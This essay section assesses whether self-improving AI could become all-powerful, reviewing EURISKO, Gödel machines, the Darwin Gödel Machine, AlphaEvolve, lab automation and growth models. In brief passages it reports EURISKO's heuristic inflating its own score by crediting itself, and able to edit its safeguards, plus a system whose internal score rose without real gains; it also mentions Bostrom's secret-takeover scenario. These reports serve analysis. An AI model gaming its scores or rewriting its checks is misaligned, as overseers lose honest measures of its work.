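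Clarke's first law, that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong, made it easier to imagine superintelligence as all-powerful. Combined with his third law, that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic, it can be used to answer almost any doubt about a superintelligence. Experts have been wrong before, the reply goes, and what sounds like magic is only technology that has not arrived yet. The same reply would defend a perpetual motion machine equally well, which is a good reason to distrust it. Scientists who dismissed aeroplanes or space travel misjudged what known physics allowed, so their mistakes are poor evidence that physics allows everything.

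Vinge's remarks about the singularity invite the same misreading. He told Reason magazine that what comes afterwards is as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm". Like his 1993 definition of the singularity, this compares two kinds of understanding, and it implies nothing about what a superintelligence could do.

### Drexler's missing step

Anyone who wanted to make a serious case needed a real way for a mind inside a computer to act on matter, rather than a fictional one like the Correlation Effect. The engineer K. Eric Drexler seemed to supply one in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He proposed "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that would build objects by putting atoms and small molecules in exactly the right places. Living cells already contain something similar, the ribosome, which builds proteins by joining amino acids in the order that a strand of genetic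 material specifies. Assemblers would also follow instructions, but Drexler expected them to build "almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist".

Two further features made the idea attractive to people thinking about superintelligence. An assembler could build copies of itself, so one would soon become billions, and production would no longer depend on large factories. Drexler also expected assemblers to make computers far faster than brains, and AI engineers running on those computers to design better molecular machines. On this view, the hard part of making anything is designing it, and a superintelligence would by definition be very good at design.

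Nanotechnology is a far more defensible source of an AI's power than lightning from a clear sky, which explains why later accounts of superintelligence so often include it. Yudkowsky's Sysop, an imagined superintelligence that manages all the matter in human-inhabited space, depends on it. Bostrom's 2014 book also uses it in a scenario in which an AI secretly prepares to take over the world.

But Drexler's claim is only about which objects can exist, and many goals, such as winning an election or predicting next year's weather, are not a matter of making an object. He also included a chapter on limits, which said that nanotechnology would still have to respect the speed of light and the finite supply of matter and energy. The power in his scheme comes mainly from the assemblers. An owner of ordinary intelligence would be immensely powerful if he had good designs for them to build. A superintelligence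 without assemblers would first have to get somebody to build one with existing tools. Nobody has yet built a general-purpose assembler of the kind Drexler described.

### "An omnipotent God on Earth"

In January 2015 the blogger Tim Urban published *The AI Revolution*, a long two-part essay with cartoons, on his site Wait But Why. It introduced many readers to the ideas of Bostrom and of the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, and Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter. It also contains perhaps the plainest popular statement of the belief that self-modifying AI would become all-powerful.

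Urban describes a possible takeoff in which an AI, after decades of work, reaches the general understanding of a small child. Within an hour it produces the theory that unifies general relativity and quantum mechanics, and ninety minutes later it is 170,000 times as intelligent as a human. He discusses experts who disagree about the timing, but he is much less cautious about what such a machine could do. If our brains could invent wifi, he argues, something a hundred, a thousand or a billion times smarter should have no trouble controlling the position of every atom in the world. In his view, it would find everything we consider magic, and every power we imagine God to have, as easy as we find switching on a light. Once it existed there would be "an omnipotent God on Earth", and the important question would be whether it was a nice one.

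Clarke was describing how advanced technology would look to an observer when he compared it to magic, whereas Urban uses the word for a list of things a machine could do. The control of atoms recalls Drexler, who wanted assemblers to put atoms into reasonable arrangements wherever somebody had installed them. Urban goes further, since his machine could control every atom in the world at any time.

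The argument from wifi is also weaker than it looks, because inventing wifi took more than thinking. It required James Clerk Maxwell's equations, Heinrich Hertz's experiments with sparks, a century of radio engineering, chip factories, and committees to agree on a standard. A more intelligent being might have needed fewer years and fewer failed attempts, but the example doesn't show how many fewer, or that thought could replace the factories. Nobody knows what "a billion times smarter" would mean either, since no scale of intelligence has a unit that can be multiplied in this way. Urban also says that nobody can know what a superintelligence would do, which is hard to reconcile with his confidence about what it could do.

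Journalists and commentators have often used the same imagery since. The investor Ian Hogarth warned in the Financial Times in 2023 of a race to build "God-like AI", by which he meant a superintelligent computer that learns and develops by itself and can transform the world around it. Such a computer would be very powerful but not omnipotent, a difference that readers who saw only the headline could easily have missed. Cybernews's interviewee expected a self-improving system to become as smart as it possibly could be, and mentioned no such limit.

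Old stories also become relevant again. In June 2026 Boing Boing's *In 1932, John W. Campbell imagined machines outliving humanity* retold Campbell's *The Last Evolution* as a story about machines that "evolve in a single night" to out-engineer the aliens. In the original, the machines lose a battle after that night, and all but two people die.

The leaders of AI companies read science fiction themselves. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) documents their fondness for Iain M. Banks's novels about the Culture, a society of great abundance run by superintelligent Minds. Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg have praised or recommended the books. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called them the best picture of a future after human-level AI. Boucher and McAvan quote the journalist Timothy Cross, who described the Minds as "mostly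 benevolent gods".

Liking the Culture novels is weak evidence that someone believes AI will become all-powerful, though. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also cites the Culture in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, but he does so to recommend its values. The same essay lists things that would hold back even a very powerful AI, including slow experiments, missing data and the laws of physics. Boucher and McAvan think the novels give Silicon Valley companies a ready-made vocabulary for justifying and imagining what they are doing, and that the companies are not simply trying to turn fiction into fact.

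Dejan Grba is harsher in *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), arguing that ideas of superintelligence and the singularity serve "infantile fantasies of omnipotence and immortality" and encourage magical thinking. This may be true of some people, but the paper is a critical essay and Grba did not measure anyone's beliefs. People's motives for believing something also don't show whether it is true.

### What the public thinks

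The best evidence on AI and magic comes from consumer research. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel, 2025) draws on data from 27 countries and six further studies. It found that the less people understood about AI, the more willing they were to use it, both between countries and between individuals.

Part of the explanation was that AI seemed magical to some people. Those who knew less about it were more likely to see it that way and to feel awe when it did something that seems to require human qualities, such as writing a poem, and this made them more willing to use it. The pattern weakened or disappeared for tasks that do not seem to need those qualities, such as analysing test results.

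These findings give little support to the idea that ignorance produces the belief in an all-powerful AI. People who knew less about AI tended to rate its abilities lower than well-informed people did, and they worried more about its ethics and its effect on humanity. They found it magical that a machine could write a poem at all, but a person can feel that way without believing the machine can do anything else. The studies also covered only existing products and did not examine beliefs about what a future AI might do after rewriting itself.

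Religious language about AI needs similar care. In *Blessed by the Algorithm*, the anthropologist Beth Singler (2020) examined Twitter posts containing that phrase. People used it when a social media feed had shown them something welcome, when their own post had spread widely, or when an app had offered them good work. Singler argues that such language shows people thinking about AI in implicitly religious ways, even when they are half joking. The phrase does credit the algorithm with power over someone's fortunes, but a recommendation system really has that power, because a company uses it to choose what millions of people see.

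Some people go much further. In May 2025 Rolling Stone reported on users who had come to believe that ChatGPT was revealing cosmic secrets to them or had chosen them for a sacred mission. Even these beliefs fall short of claim 5, because people can believe that a prophet knows hidden truths without believing that the prophet has the power to do anything about them.

No poll appears to have measured the omnipotence belief. Pollsters regularly ask whether people worry about AI, use it, or think it might threaten humanity. Someone could answer yes to the last question because an AI might help to make a single deadly virus, without thinking that any machine could do everything. The group AI Impacts has come closer in its surveys of AI researchers, which ask how likely an intelligence explosion would be once machines do nearly all research. The answers bear on the first three claims but not on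 the last.

To measure how many people hold this belief, someone would have to describe an AI that rewrites its own code and ask separately how fast it would improve, whether it would ever stop improving, and what it would still be unable to do. Until someone does, we can only infer the belief's popularity from essays, news stories and the number of critics who think it worth attacking.

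## What self-improving programs have achieved

Claim 1 of the omnipotence belief is that a program can rewrite itself to be better, and claim 2 is that each version is better at rewriting than the last. Programmers have been testing both claims for more than forty years, mostly without having the belief in mind. Judging a program against these claims requires knowing which parts of itself it could change, who or what judged the changes, how much it improved and why it stopped.

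### EURISKO

In the 1970s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that invented mathematical concepts by altering short pieces of code. AM eventually stopped finding anything useful, apparently because it could not invent new heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search. So Lenat designed its successor, EURISKO, to modify its own heuristics as well. EURISKO stored each heuristic as a record with many small fields, which other heuristics could read and edit.

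EURISKO became famous through a war game, Traveller's Trillion Credit Squadron, in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a fixed budget, following more than a hundred pages of rules. The program simulated battles between fleets, compared the winner with the loser and turned the differences into new design rules. Most human players entered about twenty large ships with enormous guns. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and full of small missile launchers. It won the American championship in 1981. The organisers then changed the rules, and a very different EURISKO fleet won again in 1982.

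In *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) reports that the program mainly found loopholes in the rules. For instance, a hit on a ship's crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat also checked the results after about every twelve hours of computing, deleting heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the victory and the program 40%, and wrote that neither could have won alone.

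EURISKO also made some progress in changing its own rules, which is what claim 2 requires. It once broadened a heuristic by replacing an "and" in its conditions with an "or". The new version flagged itself as possibly relevant far more often, but was relevant no more often than before. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would each have prevented the mistake. After further trials, it permanently kept one of these rules and a variant of another.

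It had much less success with the rest of its code. It sometimes sped itself up by replacing one test for equality with a faster one, but most such substitutions introduced bugs. Lenat also let it edit the loop that determined its next task, and he reported that this always went wrong.

One new heuristic in Lenat's program quickly reached a score of 999 out of a possible 1,000. Lenat could not see why until he watched it run. Whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, the heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers, which raised its score without improving the program. The heuristics could edit all of the code, including any safeguard Lenat added, so he eventually made a small part of the program impossible for them to change.

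EURISKO did best in new fields where experiments were quick to run, such as the war game and the design of three-dimensional computer chips. In elementary mathematics, 500 hours of computing produced 200 interesting concepts and 11 valuable heuristics, but no powerful heuristic specific to the subject. According to the EURISKO entry on LessWrong, Lenat started his next project, the knowledge base Cyc, to supply EURISKO with general knowledge. He never released EURISKO's code, so for four decades almost everything known about the program came from him. People found the code in a Stanford archive after he died in 2023.

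### Proof before every change

A program that tries out changes will make some bad ones. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a design that would never make a change without first proving that it helps. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that works as follows:

1. It starts with an ordinary problem solver and a second routine that searches for proofs.
2. It also contains axioms that describe its hardware, its own starting code, whatever its designer knows about the environment, and a formula for utility. Typically, utility is the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life.
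3. The proof searcher generates pairs, each consisting of a possible rewrite and a proof about it. It looks for a proof that making this rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the program as it is.
4. When it finds one, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

The proof in step 3 must show that the rewrite is better than the current code and also better than continuing to search, since the machine may find a better rewrite later. Schmidhuber uses this to derive a theorem that every rewrite the machine makes is the best available, given its axioms and resources.

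In theory, this establishes claim 1 and leaves room for claim 2, since the machine can improve the routine that finds improvements. But the theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite anything. The logician Kurt Gödel, after whom Schmidhuber named it, showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. If the benefit of an improvement is one of those statements, the machine has to ignore the improvement. A real machine must also ignore improvements whose benefit it cannot prove with the time and memory it has, and these probably include nearly everything an engineer would want to try. For example, whether a new tool for running tests helps an AI that writes code depends on how the AI was trained and what it is working on. Nobody has axioms from which to prove that the tool would help.

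Schmidhuber's answer was that people cannot do much either if no proof exists. Yet engineers constantly adopt changes they cannot prove useful, because they can try them and measure the result. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that a workable version of the Gödel machine could not be built until capable language models arrived, and the versions that followed dropped the proofs.

### Testing instead of proving

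The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known self-improving program. It starts with a simple coding agent, a program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those that score well and have few offspring. That agent reads the logs of its own failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system then tests the new agent on programming problems and archives it if it still works and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

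After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems in SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, while the original solved 20%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were the kind a good engineer would make. For example, later agents could view part of a file instead of all of it, and they made several attempts at a problem and had a model choose the best.

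The gains carried over to another benchmark and another language model, so they did not come only from fitting the test. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was new to it, almost as much as the agent that evolved on Polyglot. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced by the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent scored 59.5% and the original agent 19%.

One comparison bears directly on claim 2. The researchers ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes, so the agents improved but the improver did not. That version's gains tapered off quickly, and the full system overtook it. In this experiment, better agents were better at making agents, though not every time. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents, and the system succeeded partly because it could go back to any agent in the archive.

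The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its underlying language model, the tests, or the procedure for choosing which agent to modify next. A run took about two weeks and cost a lot in model fees. The researchers stopped after the 80 rounds they had planned, and they do not know whether a longer run would have kept improving. The best agent still performed worse than the leading commercial systems of the time.

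Later projects have removed some of these restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how well its descendants perform, because the agent that programs best may not produce the best descendants. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, and has made gains in several fields.

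### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, has improved the process that trains the models it runs on, though it does not rewrite itself. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, a person supplies instructions, starting code and an evaluator that scores any program automatically. Language models then propose changes to the code, the evaluator scores the resulting programs, and the best go into a database from which the next round starts.

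The system works well on problems where a computer can check the answer. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that the system looked for faster ways to multiply matrices of 54 different sizes, matched the best known method for 38 of them and beat it for 14. Its method for four-by-four matrices of complex numbers needs 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method Volker Strassen published in 1969.

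Matrix multiplication also takes up much of the time needed to train a language model. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had made one important part of this calculation 23% faster for its Gemini models, which reduced their total training time by 1%. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, this is a case of AI helping to produce its own successor, but the saving is very small. A 100-day training run would take 99 days, and halving it would take 69 successive savings of that size.

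People also do more of the work than the description suggests. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics and found that they spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. A badly chosen evaluator can let the system do what EURISKO did with its crews of 101.

### The outside check

In all these cases, the program was judged by a standard it could not change. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and distinguishes bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside standard, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which it also changes the standard or the process by which it improves. Nearly all the papers are about the bounded kind. The belief that AI would become all-powerful requires the open-ended kind, because no fixed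 test measures the ability to do everything.

The survey also found that systems improve more when the check on them is more reliable. Proof checkers are the most reliable because they never accept a false proof. Tests that run a program rank second, since a program can pass its tests and still be wrong. AI judges are less reliable, and a model's own confidence in its answers is the least reliable. Chen and colleagues call this a pattern and "not a measured law", and one person classified all the papers, but some of the experiments they describe support it well. In one, models from three companies criticized and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, so the models were increasingly rewording what they had. A single outside check in the third round helped them make progress again.

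Training can fail even when answers can be checked reliably. In another experiment, a coding model trained on problems with automatically checkable answers improved at first, but its success rate then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero. Models have also been poor at writing instructions for themselves. On the SkillsBench test, guides written by people raised an AI agent's success rate by 16.2 percentage points, while guides written by models made no measurable difference. Several newer systems aim to close that gap.

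### Training on one's own output

A language model can produce unlimited text, so it might seem that it could improve indefinitely by training on what it writes. The computer scientist Hector Zenil has argued that it cannot. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, start from the standard measure of error in training. Suppose that a model produces text with probabilities Q, and a successor with probabilities R learns to predict that text. The successor's average error is

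H(Q) + D(Q‖R).

The first term is the unpredictability of the old model's text, which the successor cannot change. The second measures how far the two models differ, and is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy, and nothing in the training would make it better than the original.

In practice, the copy is worse than the original. If each generation learns only from a finite sample of the previous one's output, rare items are sometimes missing from the sample and are then lost for good. In a simple model with N samples per generation, each generation loses, on average, 1/N of the remaining diversity.

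Chen and colleagues repeat an earlier version of Zenil's result, which held that a model must degenerate if the share of outside information in its training shrinks to nothing. Zenil and colleagues now say that this claim is too strong. The outcome depends on the total amount of correction over time. If outside data make up a half of the first update, a third of the second, a quarter of the third and so on, the share shrinks towards zero but the model still converges on the truth. If the shares are a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, half of the original error remains for ever.

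A program can also be corrected without people or new data. A chess program can learn entirely from games against itself, because the rules determine who won. A program that writes proofs can likewise learn from its own attempts, because a proof checker determines which are valid. The paper's subtitle says that the singularity is not near without "symbolic model synthesis", which means building explicit programs, equations or theories and testing them. The paper accepts that a neural network could do this, and describes the latest Claude and GPT models as moving in that direction. The result therefore rules out improvement by a system that learns from its own output without any outside check, but not by one that can run experiments.

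### In the laboratories

At AI companies, current models help people build the next ones, which is a much looser kind of feedback. Anthropic's 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement describes a progression from people writing all the code, through chatbots and coding agents, to agents that delegate work to other agents. The last stage would be agents that design and train their own successors. The essay identifies choosing research problems as the main thing still holding AI back.

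By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's new code. This does not mean that Claude does 80% of the research or that research has become five times as fast, because a few lines that express a good idea can matter more than thousands of routine ones.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures something closer to ability. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it was up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and on coding and optimization the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested. Most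 of the tasks involve software, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks whose answers a computer can check.

AI can also do some research from start to finish. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic try to make small language models behave better. The agents reduced ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Each failure had a score that the agents could try to lower, so people had already decided what to measure.

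The most complete example in the 2026 survey is A-Evolve-Training. Over several weeks, with no human involvement, it ran the later stages of training for a model with 30 billion parameters. It proposed changes, started training runs, read the results and decided what to keep. The final model came eighth out of about 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard, scoring 0.86 against 0.87 for the best human entry. During the process, the system's internal score kept rising while its results on the outside target did not improve. It then began treating a high internal score as a reason to reject a candidate. With EURISKO, Lenat had to spot this kind of problem himself. People still chose A-Evolve-Training's goal and the range of changes it could try.

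AI is much weaker at judging which research is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE* (August 2026) asked models to choose the better of two research proposals on AI safety. The best model matched the experts' choice on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for random guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With so few pairs, luck could explain a difference of several points, but these results show no sign of the rapid progress that METR found in software. SoundnessBench, a larger test described in the 2026 survey, used 1,099 proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to a conference. The twelve leading models it tested rated proposals too favourably to be trusted as a first filter.

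### The case against

Mohamed El Louadi, who teaches at the University of Tunis, argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (30 November 2025) that the intelligence explosion has remained speculation for sixty years. He writes that no system has ever shown sustained, open-ended and autonomous self-improvement, and that every attempt has produced modest gains for one or two cycles and then levelled off. By his account, people conceived every major advance in AI model design between 2023 and 2025, and even where programs evolve, people define the possible changes and the measure of success. He adds that annual spending on research grew from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6.

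Some of this was wrong when he wrote it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, published six months earlier, was still producing better agents after its 56th round. The MMLU figures are weak evidence, because scores can't exceed 100% and gains have to shrink as models approach that limit.

His point about who sets the goals was right, however, and is still largely right a year later. A-Evolve-Training and the automated alignment researchers worked towards targets that people had chosen, although programs now do more of the work of reaching those targets. The 2026 survey also mentions POISE, a system that has discovered new algorithms for training language models, so it is no longer safe to assume that every such idea comes from a person. Open-ended self-improvement in El Louadi's sense has still not appeared.

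### How far the first two claims hold

Claim 1 is true of programs whose results are measured by a reliable test they cannot tamper with. Such programs have improved their own tools, rules and working methods, and others have improved the hardware, software and training that go into their successors. Nobody has shown that a program can make itself more intelligent in general, partly because nobody has a test of general intelligence good enough to guide the process. The available tests of judgement about what to work on are small, and the models do badly on them.

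There is less evidence for Claim 2. The comparison with a fixed improver in the Darwin Gödel Machine supports it for one kind of program over 80 rounds. The laboratories' experience supports it more loosely, since each generation of models takes over more of the work of building the next. Neither shows that every version is better at rewriting than the last.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) argue in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that no system in use has convincingly reached the top level of a scale that Yampolskiy proposed, at which programs get better at improving themselves. That seems slightly too harsh, because the agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine did get better at improving agents. But the language model they ran on stayed the same, and the next model came from a company with thousands of employees and a great many chips.

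## Whether the improvement would accelerate without limit

Claim 3 is that the gains from self-improvement accelerate without limit. The simplest argument for it is the series of doublings that Yudkowsky described in 1996 and Ord attributes to Solomonoff. In this series, each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the one before, so speed becomes infinite after four years.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, because somebody has to make the new chips and check that they work. The first five doublings still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1½ months, and every later one takes a month. At month 48, when the original calculation reaches infinity, the computers are 64 times as fast as they were at the start. At month 60 they are about 262,000 times as fast. With a minimum of six months, they would be 16 times as fast at month 48 and 64 times as fast at month 60.

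Any minimum doubling time, however short, prevents speed from becoming infinite. But with the one-month minimum, speed would still rise 4,096-fold every year, so someone who believes the AI would become all-powerful could give up the claim of infinite speed without weakening their case much. They would still have to show that the doublings keep getting shorter for long enough to matter.

### The growth equation

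Most recent models of self-improvement build on one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is some measure of how good AI is, dA/dt is the rate at which it improves, and the constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent r describes how much a better AI speeds up further improvement. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before, so everything depends on whether r is below or above 1:

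- If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. A keeps growing, but more slowly than an exponential.
- If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is exponential growth.
- If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and A goes to infinity at a definite date.

Solomonoff's halving times correspond to r = 2. If r is only just above 1, growth accelerates much more slowly. If r is 1.1 and the first doubling takes two years, each doubling is about 7% shorter than the last and growth reaches infinity after thirty years. After twenty years there have been 16 doublings, compared with 10 under ordinary exponential growth. An explosion with r just above 1 is therefore hard to notice for a long time, even though forecasters often treat r = 1 as the line between an explosion and a fizzle.

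The equation can also fit the past well and then fail to predict the future. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad cites a model from 1960 in which the world's population became infinite on 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and a little over eight billion people are alive. Population growth had been speeding up for centuries, but it slowed when birth rates fell.

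### Improvement in rounds

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, although AI improves in rounds. A company trains a model, uses it for research and then trains a successor. In August 2026 Ord worked out what happens to the infinity when improvement is modelled in rounds. He calls the length of a round the "generation time", a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

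His main result is a theorem that A goes to infinity at a definite date if and only if two conditions hold. The generation times must shrink so quickly that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period, and the gains from those rounds must add up to more than any fixed limit. The first condition is necessary because a finite number of finite gains always has a finite total.

Even if the generation time approaches zero, A may never reach infinity. Suppose that the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. The sum of these times has no limit. About 12,000 rounds would be complete after ten years and about 270 million after twenty, but A would always remain finite, even if each round multiplied it by an astronomical number. If the nth round took 1/n^1.01 years instead, the sum would be about a hundred years. A would then reach infinity in about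 a century even if the gains kept shrinking, provided that their total had no limit. Shortening the rounds therefore matters far more than enlarging the gains. This can't be seen from the growth equation, which doesn't divide the improvement into rounds.

A minimum generation time is a weaker restriction than the minimum doubling time in the chip example. Suppose every round takes a month, and the first doubles A, the second quadruples it, the third multiplies it by eight, and so on. After a year, A has grown by a factor of about 3 followed by 23 zeros. The doubling time shrinks towards zero, yet A is finite on every date. Before this work, modellers who used the growth equation had to treat all growth faster than exponential as growth towards infinity. Ord thinks faster-than-exponential growth that stays finite is more likely, and Ray Kurzweil also preferred an equation of that kind.

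How long a round of improvement takes depends on what is being improved. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, designing a better way to train a model takes months, and an AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds. But that software is only a small part of what makes AI better, so rounds that change only the software soon run out of improvements. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, completed a round about every four hours, but the language model inside it never changed.

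Ord expects that an explosion, if one happens, would go through several phases. Progress is exponential while people do the research. As AI takes over, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time stops falling, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate, and eventually levels off. He adds that AI research would be dangerous even if it went only ten times as fast, because society would have to absorb a decade of progress every year.

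### When only the measurement is infinite

A quantity can also reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures. When a system stops failing, this average becomes infinite, but the share of tasks it gets right has only risen to 100%. A program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly already has an infinite average time between mistakes.

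Ord warns that some popular measures of AI behave like this, including METR's time horizons. An infinite time horizon would mean that a model could do the kinds of task in the test perfectly, however long they were. The model might still learn slowly from new experience or lack originality, and another model might solve far harder problems. Infinite efficiency would not imply unlimited ability either, because even with unlimited computing power, current training methods might not produce good judgement in subjects where nobody can check the answers automatically.

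Describing AI progress as "exponential" or "linear" says little unless the scale is named, because the same progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on another. Chess programs, for example, have gained rating points at a roughly steady rate. But ratings are logarithmic, and every 400 points multiply a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so the same improvement is exponential when measured in odds.

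### Hanson against Yudkowsky

In late 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about self-improving AI for several weeks on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. They disagreed about whether a single AI project could improve itself so quickly that it outgrew the rest of the world. Neither man's argument depended on the improvement being infinite.

Hanson pointed out that people had tried something similar. In the 1960s, Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, ran a laboratory whose staff built computer tools and used them to build better ones. The tools were excellent, but the laboratory did not get far ahead of everybody else. Hanson thought this was typical because innovations are mostly small, come from many places, and spread through trade and copying. An isolated project would have to outdo the combined efforts of everyone who was still sharing innovations.

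Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak because better tools helped his staff without improving their brains, which did the important work. An AI that improved its own intelligence would be improving the thing that made the improvements. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942. Each atom that split led to slightly more than one further split, so the power doubled every two minutes. With slightly less than one, the reaction would have died out. He also argued that a fairly small biological change had separated humans from the ancestors they share with chimpanzees, with enormous effects. Hanson gave more of the credit to culture, which let people pass on what they had learned.

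Hanson thought, based on the history of earlier economic transitions, that the world economy might one day double every few weeks, most likely after people learned to run copies of human minds on computers. But he objected to the idea that one machine would produce such growth alone.

The record since then fits Hanson's picture better. Large companies build the leading AI systems from enormous quantities of data, and they borrow freely from one another and from universities. But people still choose the research problems, so the loop that Yudkowsky described has not yet closed, and his argument about what would happen once it does remains untested. The reactor comparison shows how much depends on whether each round of progress produces more than one round's worth of further progress, but not whether AI research meets that condition.

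### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, rejected the whole idea in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that general intelligence does not exist and that every mind is specialised for the problems it meets. He also argued that a person's capability comes only partly from the brain, and the rest from the body, upbringing, tools and above all civilisation. He noted that very few people with exceptionally high IQs make exceptional discoveries, which suggests that their surroundings limit them more than their brains do. On this view, redesigning the brain alone cannot make a mind far more capable.

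He also argued that the world is already full of self-improving systems and that none has improved explosively. Science is the closest example, since discoveries provide the instruments and methods for further discoveries. Far more scientists worked in the second half of the twentieth century than in the first, but in his judgement physics advanced no faster. Good ideas become harder to find, and researchers spend more of their time keeping up with one another's work.

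Yudkowsky published a reply the same year. He accepted that no mind is best at every conceivable problem, but pointed out that the real world contains only one, fairly orderly, set of problems. Humans are better than chimpanzees at an enormous range of tasks that neither evolved to do, such as building rockets. A chimpanzee raised by scientists would not become a scientist, so ability depends heavily on the brain as well as on surroundings. He also argued that the history of science does not show how fast progress would be if minds improved, because researchers' brains had stayed much the same throughout.

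The comparison with science shows that large increases in effort can produce steady rather than accelerating progress. It is less informative about self-improving AI, because a discovery in physics doesn't quickly produce more physicists. Over very long periods, technology did increase the number of people, and growth accelerated. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer's finding that over the last million years the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. That trend ended, but only after it had transformed the world, so Chollet went too far in saying that self-improving systems cannot achieve even exponential progress in practice.

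### Thorstad's five reasons

Thorstad leaves aside what intelligence is and grants that AI may become about as intelligent as people. He denies that its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude greater than ours. He gives five reasons for doubt, then examines the arguments for such growth.

Thorstad first argues that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its original level in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. That result deserves suspicion, but the objection weakens as the claim becomes more modest, and long periods of exponential growth do occur in computing. According to figures Thorstad quotes, the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, doubling every two years.

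Good ideas also become harder to find. For each billion dollars spent on research, drug companies won approval for more than forty drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell 18-fold. Thorstad argues that using AIs as researchers would not change this, because the easy discoveries have already been made. He is right, but chips kept improving during those years because companies hired more researchers. Self-improving AI would supply its own extra researchers, so the outcome depends on whether their number grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

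The third reason is that bottlenecks limit the overall speed. If nine-tenths of the work became instantaneous and the other tenth could not speed up at all, the whole process would be only ten times faster. In AI research, the slow part might be building a factory or waiting for an experiment. This is a strong argument against unlimited acceleration and against a takeoff within hours. It is a weaker argument against rapid progress, because a tenfold speed-up would itself be drastic and AI might later take over part of the remaining tenth.

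Fourth, physical constraints limit what AI could gain from better chips. The transistors on the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. But these constraints don't prevent AI from finding better software for existing chips. Claim 4, on the ceiling on intelligence, concerns how far intelligence could exceed the human level.

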